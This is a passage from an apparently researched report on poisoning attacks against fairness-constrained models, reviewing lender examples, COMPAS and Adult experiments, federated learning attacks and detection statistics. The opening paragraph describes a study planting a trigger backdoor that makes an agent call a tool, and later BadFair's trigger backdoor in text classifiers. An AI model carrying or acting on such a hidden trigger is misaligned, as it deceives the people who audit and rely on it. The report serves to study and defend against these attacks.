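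*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made an agent call a tool when a trigger appeared. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted it reliably, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The share of poison affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models called the tool on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

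Clean data hardly ever contain a rare trigger, so more clean text adds hardly any counterexamples. But every genuine applicant from group B who repaid is a counterexample to "people in group B default". Reversing the decision about the earlier 100 identical applicants took 41 false defaults. With 10,000 such applicants and the same repayment rate, it would take 4,001. The attack depends on the poison's share among similar records, so a fixed number of records can still be enough against a very small group, as with the 48 relabelled trucks.

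*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy in a simplified mathematical model. For small shares of poison, the change in clean accuracy is at most proportional to the square of the share, so it quickly becomes negligible as the share shrinks. In their theory, the share still affects how strong the trigger must be. If clean data grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger has to be about 2.1 times as strong in a model that learns its own features, and 4.5 times as strong in a linear one.

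### Why no universal percentage follows

Theory does not support a universal percentage at which accuracy collapses. At ε = 0.1, where poison is 9.1% of the data, a method that minimises mistakes can lose at most 10 points of accuracy, but logistic regression lost 64 points on the digits. Solans and colleagues observed a change near 20%, but that share is not a threshold in any of these results.

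The closest thing to a universal threshold is a poison share of 50%, at which a lender without trusted data can no longer be guaranteed a model that does better than guessing. At that share, an attacker can copy every genuine record and reverse its label, which leaves no information in the combined data about which labels are right. Other poison can do far less damage at the same share, as Chan and Tong's nearest-neighbours result on COMPAS showed.

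## Why models trained to be fair can lose more accuracy

A lender worried about discrimination might use a fairness-constrained model, which has to keep a chosen gap between groups small on the training data. This constraint may not protect the lender against a fairness poisoning attack, because the attacker has altered the data on which the lender measures the gap. If the gap doesn't exist among genuine applicants, closing it can lead the model to make wrong decisions about many of them.

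### How ten false records can cause 160 mistakes

Suppose 960 of the lender's 1,000 genuine applicants belong to group A and 40 to group B. Half of each group would repay, and credit history perfectly predicts who would. A model that approves everyone with a good history and rejects everyone else makes no mistakes and treats the groups identically.

An attacker adds ten records of people in group B with bad histories who are falsely labeled as having repaid, a poison ratio of only 0.01. A lender who trains for accuracy alone can ignore these records, because 20 genuine defaulters in group B have the same history. But on the poisoned data, that lender's model approves only 20 of group B's 30 apparent repayers, a true positive rate of 67%, compared with 100% in group A.

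Now suppose the lender requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. To raise group B's apparent true positive rate, the model would have to approve people with bad histories in group B and approve defaulters in group A at the same rate. Lowering group A's true positive rate causes fewer mistakes. The most accurate model that satisfies the rule refuses a third of group A's 480 repayers, picked at random, so it makes 160 mistakes, all in the group the attacker did not poison. The model is fair on the poisoned data, but among genuine applicants it approves every repayer in group B and only two-thirds of those in group A.

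How much accuracy the model loses depends on the fairness rule and on whether the model uses group membership as an input. The table shows accuracy on genuine applicants after the attack, assuming the model can decide some cases at random.

| What the lender requires | Model uses group membership | Model doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Equal approval rates | 99.7% | 50% |
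| Equal true positive rates | 98% | 50% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 84% | 50% |

A model that uses group membership can meet the two middle requirements with little loss of accuracy, by approving some or all of group B's defaulters. Without that input, it has to treat bad histories the same way in both groups. It can then make the rates exactly equal only by approving good and bad histories equally often, and a single false record would be enough to cause this. If the lender allowed the rates to differ by up to 0.1, the two figures in the bottom row would rise to about 90% and 65%.

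Group B's small size makes the attack possible. Blum and colleagues show that poison making up a share α of the data can change a fixed model's apparent approval rate in a group by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α),

where r is the group's share of the genuine data. Here, ten records can change group B's rate by up to 20 percentage points, but group A's by only about one. For the true positive rate, r counts only the group's repayers, so the limit for group B is 33 points. In ordinary training, each false record has the same weight as any other record. Under a fairness rule the two groups' rates count equally, so a record in the smaller group has far more influence.

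### Poison can change which fair model looks best

Poison can also do damage without creating an apparent gap. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five men and five women who want loans. The lender ranks them by a score and approves everyone above a cut-off. The six applicants with the highest scores, four men and two women, would repay.

One ranking that fits their figures, from lowest to highest, is F M F F M F M M F M. If the lender requires equal approval rates for men and women, it can approve everybody, the top eight, the top two or nobody. Approving the top eight gets the most decisions right, eight out of ten. An attacker then relabels the fifth and seventh applicants, both men who would repay, as defaulters. On the poisoned labels, approving the top eight gives six correct decisions and approving the top two gives eight, so the lender switches to the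 top two and its accuracy on the true labels falls from 80% to 60%.

Approval rates don't depend on labels, so the attack doesn't change them. It works because the acceptable cut-offs are far apart, and a small change in the labels makes the lender switch from one to another.

Roh and colleagues report that poisoning would lower the accuracy of a lender with no fairness rule from 100% to 90%. But that figure depends on which of two cut-offs the lender chooses, since both fit the poisoned labels equally well. The other cut-off would lower its accuracy to 70%, a bigger fall than the fair lender's.

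### Attacks on fair models in practice

Chang and colleagues tested whether fair models lose more accuracy than ordinary ones on two datasets, COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, and Adult, with gender. In their sampling attack, the attacker can only choose which real records to add, while in the labelling attack they can also reverse the records' labels. The versions aimed at fair models add records one at a time, each time picking the one that scores highest on a combination of prediction error and fairness gap.

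They trained fair logistic regression models in two ways. The "reductions" method retrains the model repeatedly, changing the penalties for different mistakes, until the equalized odds difference on the training data is within a set tolerance. The "post-processing" method trains an ordinary model and then changes some of its predictions at random to remove that difference.

The table shows test accuracy on COMPAS at ε = 0.1, averaged over 100 runs. The attacker designed this poison against ordinary models.

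| | Ordinary | Reductions, tolerance 0.1 | Reductions, tolerance 0.01 | Post-processing, no gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Sampling attack | 87.6% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Labelling attack | 84.8% | 76.3% | 73.3% | 68.3% |

The sampling attack lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.1 points and the fair models' accuracy by 12.5 to 16.6 points. Poison aimed at fair models lowered the stricter reductions model's accuracy further, to 73.1% with sampling and 71.0% with labelling. At ε = 0.2, the fair models' accuracy was close to the roughly 61% that a model would get by always predicting the same class.

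Accuracy losses on the Adult dataset were smaller. The strongest labelling attacks lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 points and the fair models' accuracy by 9 to 13. With sampling attacks, the losses were 0.3 points for the ordinary model and 2 to 3.4 points for the fair models.

Chang and colleagues conclude that exact fairness leads to the largest drop in accuracy. The post-processed model did end up with the lowest accuracy on COMPAS, but it had started about six points behind. Under the strongest attacks, the stricter reductions model lost more accuracy from its starting point than the post-processed model did.

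The most damaging poison went mostly into the smallest combination of group and label, people in the smaller group with positive labels. On COMPAS, they made up 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 152 records. At ε = 0.1 the attacker adds 211 records, which by the formula above could change the smaller group's apparent true positive rate by up to 58 points. On Adult, the sampling attacker ran out of such records at ε = 0.077, and adding other records did no further harm.

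Models trained to be fair lost more accuracy in the larger group, while ordinary models lost more in the smaller group. This matches the lender example, where all 160 mistakes were in group A.

The most direct evidence for how this happens comes from the training data. With the reductions method on COMPAS, a tighter fairness tolerance raised accuracy on the poisoned records and lowered it on the clean ones. The model fit the poison by getting more decisions about genuine people wrong. With post-processing, accuracy on the poisoned records stayed about as low as the ordinary model's, but accuracy on the clean records still fell because the method closed the apparent gap by changing predictions about the larger group.

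The fair models also became less fair on the test data. Under one sampling attack at ε = 0.1, the equalized odds difference rose from 0.06 to 0.37 for the stricter reductions model and from 0.07 to 0.53 for post-processing. An ordinary model had a gap of 0.21 without an attack. Both fair models still had almost no gap on the training data, so a lender that checked only that data would have missed the problem.

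These experiments exaggerate how accurate the models would normally be. Chang and colleagues kept only the 60% of COMPAS records on which a preliminary model did best, which raised clean accuracy from about 67% to 94%. They then gave the attacker the hard records they had removed. The sampling attack therefore adds real records with real labels, but many are of a kind rarely found in the test data. Even hard records picked at random lowered the stricter reductions model's accuracy to 88.2%, while the ordinary model lost none. The comparison between models is still informative, but a lender whose model has typical COMPAS accuracy has much less accuracy to lose.

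### Different fairness rules, different losses

Like Mehrabi and colleagues, Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, let the attacker weigh accuracy damage against fairness damage. Their attacker maximizes

w × accuracy loss + (1 − w) × γ × fairness violation.

The weight w runs from 0, for an attacker who wants only to damage fairness, to 1, for one who wants only to damage accuracy. (Van and colleagues call this weight α, but here α is the poison share.) The factor γ puts the two kinds of damage on the same scale.

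They attacked support vector machines on a similarly filtered version of COMPAS, at ε = 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.12 on the equalized odds difference, the clean model had 95.0% accuracy and a test gap of 0.108. A sampling attack with w = 1 lowered accuracy to 81.1% and narrowed the gap to 0.083. Even with w = 0, when the attacker aimed only to make the model less fair, the attack lowered accuracy by almost ten points, to 85.3%, and widened the gap only slightly, to 0.126. Changing features worked better for that attacker, giving a gap of 0.195 with 90.8% accuracy.

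Tightening the tolerance had opposite effects under different fairness rules. The next table uses the sampling attack with w = 0.

| Fairness rule | Tolerance | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Clean gap | Poisoned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.12 | 95.0% | 85.3% | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Equalized odds | 0.05 | 94.8% | 80.2% | 0.082 | 0.185 |
| Statistical parity | 0.12 | 88.7% | 85.3% | 0.175 | 0.195 |
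| Statistical parity | 0.05 | 76.8% | 75.0% | 0.095 | 0.099 |

Under equalized odds, the attack cost the stricter model 14.6 points of accuracy, compared with 9.7 for the looser model, and the stricter model's gap widened much more. The stricter model lost less than the looser one under statistical parity, 1.8 points compared with 3.4, and its gap hardly changed. It was still far less accurate than the looser model, but nearly all of that difference came from the fairness rule and existed before the attack. Van and colleagues don't include an ordinary model in these comparisons, so they can't show whether poisoning does more harm under either rule than it would with no rule.

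Accuracy and fairness also worsened at different amounts of poison. In one series of sampling attacks under equalized odds, accuracy fell by 12.8 points by ε = 0.05, while the fairness gap stayed about the same. Tripling the poison to ε = 0.15 lowered accuracy by only 2.2 more points but widened the gap from 0.082 to 0.134.

### When ordinary models lose just as much

Roh and colleagues' experiments are less one-sided than their example. They relabelled 10% of the training data, all from one group, choosing the changes that would reduce accuracy most. They first used artificial data to test a fair model that Zafar and colleagues designed in 2017. They varied how strictly the model enforced fairness and plotted its accuracy against disparate impact. The poison made the model less accurate at each level of fairness.

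They then compared several methods, setting the fair ones to a disparate impact of around 0.8 where possible. The figures below are the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Method | Artificial data | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no fairness rule | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Zafar and colleagues' model | 4.6 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Reweighting to correct biased labels | 4.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
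| Adversarial debiasing | 4.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| FR-Train | gained 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

On the artificial data, ordinary logistic regression lost more accuracy than any fair method. Across all three datasets, the existing fair methods lost more than logistic regression in only four of nine cases. Adversarial debiasing had all of the largest losses. In this method, a second network learns to guess people's groups from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learns to prevent it. These results suggest that the choice of training method can affect accuracy loss more than whether the method enforces fairness.

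Roh and colleagues propose FR-Train as a remedy. It adds a third network that learns to distinguish training records paired with the classifier's predictions from trusted records paired with reliable labels. The classifier learns to make the two kinds of record indistinguishable, and training records that resemble the trusted ones get more weight.

The trusted set can be small. It was 10% of the size of the training data in the artificial test and 5% in the others, where Roh and colleagues paid online workers to label the records. A set of 0.1% made the results worse until they reduced its influence. FR-Train's results also vary between runs. Its accuracy on poisoned COMPAS data averaged 65.3% over ten runs, compared with 67.0% in the main results.

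Cleaning the data first and enforcing fairness afterwards was less reliable. When Roh and colleagues combined Zafar and colleagues' model with an existing method that gives bad records less weight, the model's accuracy on the poisoned artificial data was 52.9%.

### Losing fairness without losing accuracy

A lender watching for a drop in accuracy could miss an attack on a fair model. Ruiz Guinazu's master's thesis at UCLouvain in Belgium, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), compared three kinds of logistic regression on five datasets. The first had no fairness rule. The second, from Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance between group membership and people's distance from the decision boundary. The third, a maximum-entropy model, keeps its predicted probabilities as uncertain as the data allow and limits their covariance with group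 membership directly.

Ruiz Guinazu first used the attack by Solans and colleagues, with poison equal to 1%, 5% and 15% of the training set. At 15%, the average SPD of Zafar and colleagues' model rose from 0.074 to 0.215, while its accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. Ruiz Guinazu calls this a "silent failure mode". With the same amount of poison, the maximum-entropy model had an average SPD of only 0.063, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% on a dataset of law students. In preliminary runs with more poison, all three models lost so much accuracy that the comparison stopped being useful.

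A plausible explanation is that a record's distance from the decision boundary has no limit, so one extreme poisoned record can offset many ordinary ones in the covariance. The model can then satisfy its fairness rule while treating real people unequally. A predicted probability can't go above 1, which limits how much one record can offset.

The second attack, by Jo and colleagues, changes the group recorded for some people. At the tightest fairness setting, it raised the maximum-entropy model's average SPD from 0.063 to 0.187 and slightly improved its accuracy, as expected when an attack undoes the fairness rule. Neither fair model consistently resisted this attack better than the other.

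Neither attack had a statistically significant effect on the model with no fairness rule. Ruiz Guinazu goes too far in concluding that enforcing fairness is what makes logistic regression vulnerable. The second attack couldn't have affected that model, because it changes only the recorded groups, which the model never uses in training. Solans and colleagues did widen the gap in ordinary models using the first attack. The thesis also describes optimising a single poisoned point in each run, which seems inconsistent with poison making up 15% of the data. The result for Zafar and colleagues' model is a good reason to check fairness separately from accuracy, but it needs replication.

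### What the conflict depends on

Chang and colleagues suspect a fundamental trade-off between fairness and robustness to poison. The evidence for this trade-off is strongest when the fairness rule equalizes error rates and one combination of group and label is rare. If the four combinations in their COMPAS data had been equally common, the same 211 poisoned records could have changed a true positive rate by at most 29 percentage points instead of 58. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) similarly argues that fairness measures can expose under-represented groups to attack by giving them more influence.

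Requiring equal approval rates is a weaker example of this problem, because Blum and colleagues showed that lenders can limit the loss of accuracy by deciding some cases at random. But two applicants with identical records could then get different answers.

Fairness rules can even help correct for bad data. Chang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Blum and Stangl about data in which labels are wrong, or records are missing, at a uniform rate within part of the population. Requiring equal true positive rates across groups during training can then recover the most accurate model for the true data, given unlimited records and a separate model for each group. Poison is harder to correct for because the attacker picks the records that will do the most damage.

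Later methods address different parts of the problem. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) deals with selecting training records. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) handles unreliable group labels by requiring fairness across a range of possible true groups, but it is designed for accidental errors. In federated learning, if the server's rule for combining updates takes fairness into account, a participant can craft updates to exploit it. *Fairis* (2026) therefore limits each participant's influence.

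## How attackers weigh a larger gap against visible accuracy loss

Attackers who need the lender to use the model have a reason to limit the gap, while those who only want to embarrass the lender have less reason to do so. Researchers write these preferences as a formula, and the attack searches for the poison that scores best on it. Published attacks use at least three kinds of formula, which can lead to very different models even with the same data and amount of poison.

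### Three ways to state the goal

In their influence attack, Mehrabi and colleagues maximise

accuracy loss + λ × unfairness,

so the attacker gains from both kinds of damage. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, consider a participant in federated learning who wants the shared model to stay accurate. This attacker minimises

ordinary loss − λ × unfairness.

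The ordinary loss rises as the model fits the attacker's own records worse, so mistakes now count against the attacker.

In both formulas, a higher λ gives more weight to unfairness. When λ is 0, the first attacker tries only to reduce accuracy, and the second acts as an honest participant. As λ rises, the first attacker focuses less on reducing accuracy, while the second becomes more willing to reduce it.

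The earlier example, in which each applicant's probability of repaying ranges evenly from 0 to 1, gives exact figures. Suppose an attacker could choose every decision directly, counting the share of wrong decisions as the loss and the SPD as unfairness. Each group is half of the population, so reversing the best decision about people with probability p costs half of |2p − 1| in accuracy for each unit of SPD it adds. Under the second formula, the reversal pays off when that cost is below λ, which means whenever p is within λ of 1/2. Until λ reaches 0.5, the result is

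SPD = 2λ and accuracy = 0.75 − λ².

The first attacker starts by getting as many decisions wrong as possible, and ends up with the same SPD but an accuracy of 0.25 + λ².

| λ | SPD under either formula | Accuracy, first formula | Accuracy, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

At λ = 0.5 both attackers choose the same model, which sorts everyone by group, and a higher λ changes nothing. Real poison can only affect the model through the lender's training, so it would rarely produce a result as extreme as the 25% in the first row. But the direction of the effect holds generally, and readers can't tell what a "high λ" means for accuracy without checking which formula it belongs to.

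The third kind of attacker maximises unfairness on the condition that

accuracy ≥ clean accuracy − tolerance.

*Fairis* defines its adversary this way. In the same example, a tolerance of one percentage point allows an SPD of 0.2, and a tolerance of four points allows 0.4, so quadrupling the tolerance only doubles the gap.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues used an earlier version of this condition in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023). A graph neural network classifies people partly by their links to others, and the attacker adds or removes links. The tolerance limits how much the surrogate model's training loss can change in either direction, because a sudden improvement could also make the model's owner suspicious. With a tolerance of 5%, the loss changed by less than 0.5%. Without the condition, it changed much more as the attacker altered more links.

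Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a wider gap. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that alters the links after training. Against an ordinary graph model on Facebook data, accuracy stayed at about 81% and the SPD rose from 0.053 to 0.081. On data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, accuracy stayed at about 67% but the SPD fell from 0.071 to 0.051. They attribute weaker results against ordinary models to the surrogate, which they trained with a fairness term that the target lacked.

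### How each rule chooses

Suppose an attacker on the lender has five candidate datasets, which would produce the following models.

| Model | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 0.36 |
| Candidate 1 | 79% | 0.46 |
| Candidate 2 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Candidate 3 | 72% | 0.70 |
| Candidate 4 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Candidate 5 | 50% | 0.40 |

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Accuracy loss + λ × SPD, λ = 0.15 | Candidate 5 |
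| Accuracy loss + λ × SPD, λ = 0.5 | Candidate 4 |
| Share of mistakes − λ × SPD, λ = 0.15 | Candidate 1 |
| Share of mistakes − λ × SPD, λ = 0.5 | Candidate 4 |
| Widest SPD within 1 point of clean accuracy | Candidate 1 |
| Widest SPD within 5 points | Candidate 2 |
| Widest SPD within 10 points | Candidate 3 |

At λ = 0.15, the first formula selects a model that is right half the time, while the second selects one that is nearly as accurate as the clean model. At λ = 0.5, both select the model that sorts people purely by group.

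An attacker using the second formula never picks candidate 2, whatever the value of λ. Moving from candidate 1 to candidate 2 loses 3.3 points of accuracy for each 0.1 of SPD gained, while moving from candidate 2 to candidate 3 loses only 2.8, so any λ high enough to justify the first move also justifies the second. An attacker with a tolerance of five points does pick candidate 2. The more important difference is that λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for each increase in the gap but doesn't limit the total loss, so the attacker will accept any loss of accuracy if the gap widens enough.

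### Chan and Tong's selection score

The score that Chan and Tong use to choose among their candidate datasets compares each poisoned model with the clean one:

score = ΔU/U₀ + a × ΔA/A₀ + b × min(ΔA/A₀, 0).

U is the average of the SPD and the equalized odds difference, A is accuracy, and U₀ and A₀ are the clean model's values. The weights a and b are α and β in the paper, but here α is the poison share. The last term applies only when accuracy falls, so a loss of accuracy has weight a + b, while a gain has only weight a. As long as the model is at least as accurate as the clean one, the attacker can concentrate on the gap.

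Both weights are 0.5 in the main tests, which makes the accuracy penalty weaker than it sounds. Using the SPD alone for U, candidate 4 has a 178% wider gap and 25% lower accuracy than the clean model, so its score is 1.78 − 0.25 = 1.53. Candidate 3 scores only 0.84. The two weights would have to add up to more than 5.6 for candidate 3 to score higher.

The score divides each change by its starting value, and fairness gaps usually start small. At the default weights, a drop to zero accuracy would carry a penalty of only 1, the same amount the attacker gains by doubling the gap. For the lender's model, 0.01 of extra SPD offsets up to 2.2 points of lost accuracy. If the clean model were fairer, the same increase in SPD would offset an even larger loss.

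This may help explain why the attack reduced accuracy so much at ε = 1. For naive Bayes on COMPAS, both fairness measures rose by about 0.78. If those figures are right, neither measure can have started above 0.23, so the fairness part of the score was at least 3.4. The score also only ranks the available candidates, so if all of them push the model towards sorting people by group, no choice of weights will select a mild one.

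When Chan and Tong lowered both weights to 0.1, the chosen models' fairness gaps exactly matched those of models chosen for unfairness alone. Higher weights brought the results closer to those from choosing the most accurate model. The score was most useful on COMPAS, where several candidates had equally wide gaps but different error rates, and even weights of 0.1 were enough to pick an accurate one. (Their pseudocode returns the candidate with the lowest score, but the text makes clear that they want the highest.)

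### One attack with two very different results

Kasyap and colleagues tested the second kind of objective on the Adult dataset. Ten participants, one or two of them malicious, trained a small neural network over 50 rounds. The attackers changed their own training objective and sent the resulting updates to the server, so they did not need false records. The figures below are averages of ten runs with plain averaging, in which the server weights each update in proportion to the participant's number of records.

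| How the records were divided | Malicious participants | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 70.8% | 0.371 |
| At random | 1 | 72.4% | 0.443 |
| At random | 2 | 71.3% | 0.498 |
| By an attribute | 0 | 72.3% | 0.314 |
| By an attribute | 1 | 59.6% | 0.591 |
| By an attribute | 2 | 50.3% | 0.986 |

With records divided at random, two attackers raised the SPD by 0.127 and accuracy ended half a point higher than without them, so nobody would notice the attack from the accuracy. Small rises in accuracy like this one probably mean nothing, since the results have no error ranges and the accuracy without an attack varied from 67.0% to 72.4% depending on how the server combined updates. Accuracy is also a poor way to detect attacks on this dataset. Three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be right about 75% of the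 time, more often than any model in the table.

Dividing the records by an attribute simulates banks that serve different populations. With this division, one attacker lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and two lowered it by 22, whereas the same attack was hard to notice with the other division. An SPD of 0.986 means the model sorted people almost entirely by group, so its accuracy had to be close to P(Y = S).

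The reason isn't clear. Kasyap and colleagues blame class imbalance in one place and differences between the participants' data in another, but they test neither explanation. The attackers may also have held a larger share of the records in the second setting, which would have given their updates more weight, but the paper doesn't report how many records each participant held.

The objective does little to prevent this kind of collapse because it counts mistakes on the attacker's own records, which may look very different from everyone else's. If those records cover only some kinds of people, the objective doesn't penalize mistakes about the rest. A tolerance would not necessarily solve this. In *Fairis*, for example, the tolerance applies to the malicious participant's own model rather than to the shared one.

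Four server rules meant to resist malicious updates didn't prevent the collapse either. With two attackers and records divided by an attribute, models trained with these rules ended with SPDs of 0.946 to 0.987 and accuracies of 48% to 51%. FairTrade, a method that balances accuracy against fairness, kept the SPD to 0.085, but its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. A lender using FairTrade that checked only the SPD would have missed most of the damage, whereas the usual problem is that checking only accuracy misses the unfairness.

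On four other datasets, with records divided at random and plain averaging, the attack worked more as intended. It never lowered accuracy by more than 2.7 points, and two attackers raised the SPD by between 0.036 and 0.093. The abstract's claim that the attack "maintains global accuracy" is reasonable for data divided at random but wrong for the attribute-based test.

### What "up to 90%" means

In the same abstract, Kasyap and colleagues report an increase in bias of up to 90%, even with a single malicious participant. They calculate this figure by dividing the increase in the gap by the gap after the attack, whereas a percentage increase normally uses the value before the change.

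| Test | SPD before and after | Absolute increase | Increase as a share of the final SPD | Ordinary percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, divided at random, plain averaging, one attacker | 0.371, 0.443 | 0.072 | 16% | 19% |
| Adult, divided by attribute, plain averaging, two attackers | 0.314, 0.986 | 0.672 | 68% | 214% |
| KDD, divided at random, FairTrade, one attacker | 0.001, 0.010 | 0.009 | 90% | 900% |

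The 90% in the last row comes from KDD, a dataset on which FairTrade had almost eliminated the gap. After the attack, the two groups' rates of positive predictions differed by one percentage point, compared with 15 points for plain averaging without any attack.

By both percentages, this change is larger than the one that made a model sort almost everyone by group. The paper's percentage can't exceed 100% however bad the attack is, and the ordinary percentage becomes enormous when the starting gap is close to zero. Rounding makes this worse, because a reported SPD of 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Of the three columns, only the absolute increase reflects how many people the attack affected.

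### Attacks that are said to preserve accuracy

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes an attack in which malicious participants in federated learning try to keep the shared model accurate for one group while making it worse for another. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell from 83% to 80% while the gap between one group's positive rate and the overall rate rose from 0.27 to 0.44. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell from 91% to 88% and the gap rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

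This attack still faces the trade-off, losing three points of accuracy in both tests. But it concentrates the harm on one group, so the overall figure understates that group's loss. If the group made up 15% of the people and all the additional mistakes affected its members, a three-point loss overall would be a 20-point loss for the group.

The results may also depend on the setting. When Kasyap and colleagues ran the same attack on Adult with one malicious participant out of ten and plain averaging, the SPD stayed at 0.371. Meerza and Liu had given each participant a 20% chance of being malicious and had compared white and non-white people.

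*Are Your Models Still Fair?*, by Luo, Huang and colleagues, describes NIFA, an attack on graph models. The attacker adds fake accounts to a social network and links them to real people, without changing any existing account, link or label. A graph model combines each person's details with those of the accounts they are linked to, so the fake accounts affect what it learns. Each fake account links only to people in one group, which increases the differences the model learns between the two groups. The attacker needs to know the network, the labels and everyone's group, but not the model.

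The number of fake accounts was 1% of the number of labelled people, or 102 accounts in Pokec-z, 87 in Pokec-n and 32 in DBLP. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples of the Pokec network with more than 66,000 users each, and DBLP is a network of about 20,000 researchers. Most people in these networks have no label, so the fake accounts made up less than 0.2% of all accounts. They made up a larger share of the links. Each fake account in Pokec-z had 50 links, and together these added about 0.8% to the existing links.

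The table shows the results for a standard graph model, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | SPD before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 71.2%, 70.5% | 0.071, 0.174 |
| Pokec-n | 70.9%, 70.1% | 0.009, 0.101 |
| DBLP | 95.9%, 93.4% | 0.038, 0.135 |

An increase of about 0.1 in SPD with a loss of less than a point of accuracy is consistent with the trade-off, because the earlier calculations would predict a loss that small for a moderate gap. The fake accounts link to borderline cases, the people a model is least certain about.

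The results on DBLP fit this explanation. A model that is right 96% of the time probably has few borderline cases, so widening the gap should lower its accuracy more. The SPD rose about as much as on the other two datasets, but accuracy fell about three times as much. Across the four ordinary graph models that Luo and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.1 points on DBLP and by at most 1.3 points on the Pokec data. Adding more fake accounts usually widened the gap and lowered accuracy further. None of the attacked models in their main tests had an SPD above 0.19, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy would fall with larger gaps.

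The attack also worked on three models designed to be fair. In the most extreme case, on Pokec-n, the SPD rose from 0.004 to 0.118 while accuracy fell by one point. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the people running the model check only its performance on its ordinary task. An increase of 0.1 in SPD would be obvious to anyone who measured it.

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) describes a backdoor attack on models that classify text. The poisoned model treats groups about equally on ordinary text, but misclassifies text about one group when it contains a trigger. In a test on abusive comments, accuracy without the trigger fell from 89.3% to 88.4%, and the difference in accuracy between the groups rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points. With the trigger, the difference was 45.5 points.

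Such a large difference means that the model makes many mistakes about the targeted group, so it still loses accuracy, but only on text containing the trigger. A test set of ordinary comments doesn't contain the trigger, so it would show neither the gap nor the mistakes. The attack is only useful to someone who can put the trigger into the text that the model later processes. People who post abusive comments can do that because they write the comments themselves.

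## What defenders can detect from accuracy, training behaviour and group audits

A lender can notice a loss of accuracy only if it is larger than the chance error in measuring accuracy. With a few hundred test cases, that error is several percentage points, and many of the attacks described so far reduce accuracy by less than that. Comparing the groups directly is far more sensitive, but only if the lender has enough people in each group, knows who belongs to which, and uses test data that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

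### How much accuracy can disappear unnoticed

If a model is right about a share a of applicants and the lender tests it on n of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

The standard error of measured accuracy is about 3.2 percentage points for German Credit (200 test cases, 70% accuracy) and about 1.2 points for COMPAS (1,443 test cases, 67% accuracy). Measured accuracy usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so a German Credit score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64% to 76%.

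The lender also needs an earlier score for comparison, such as that of last year's model on last year's test cases. That score has its own error, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points with 200 cases in each test and 1.8 points with 1,443. At the usual 5% level, a drop is statistically significant only if it exceeds roughly 9 points with 200 cases per test, or 3.4 points with 1,443. The lender would still miss a true drop of exactly that size about half the time.

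Testing both models on the same cases is more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students taking an exam. If they sat it in different years, the one with the higher score may just have had easier questions, which can't happen if they answered the same ones. Only the cases on which one model is right and the other wrong now affect the comparison. If the old model alone is right on a share b of cases, and the new model alone on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

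√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

Suppose the new model reverses 20 of 200 decisions, of which 14 were right and 6 were wrong. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 instead of 4.6. The drop still isn't significant, but with the same percentages and 1,443 cases, the standard error would be 0.8 and the drop would be clearly significant.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many test cases give an 80% chance of telling a 65% accurate model from a 60% accurate one. Testing both models on the same cases takes 1,028 cases if the correlation between their correct answers is 0.30, while separate tests take 1,471 per model. Across 40 real comparisons of language models, sharing the cases cut the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever it is practical.

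A lender under attack often can't tell whether poison has lowered its model's accuracy, because it needs a clean model for comparison and can't train one without knowing which records are false. Last year's model may have learned from the same brokers' records, and if the economy has changed since then, a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with poison. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes a defence called De-Pois that trains a companion model for comparison, but it needs clean samples to start. FR-Train also needs a trusted dataset.

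Defences that compare the training data with verified examples need those examples to be very clean. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, cites tests of five such defences, whose performance collapsed when less than 1% of the verified examples were poisoned. One image detector did worse than random selection with a single bad image among 100.

### Why a group audit changes the attacker's problem

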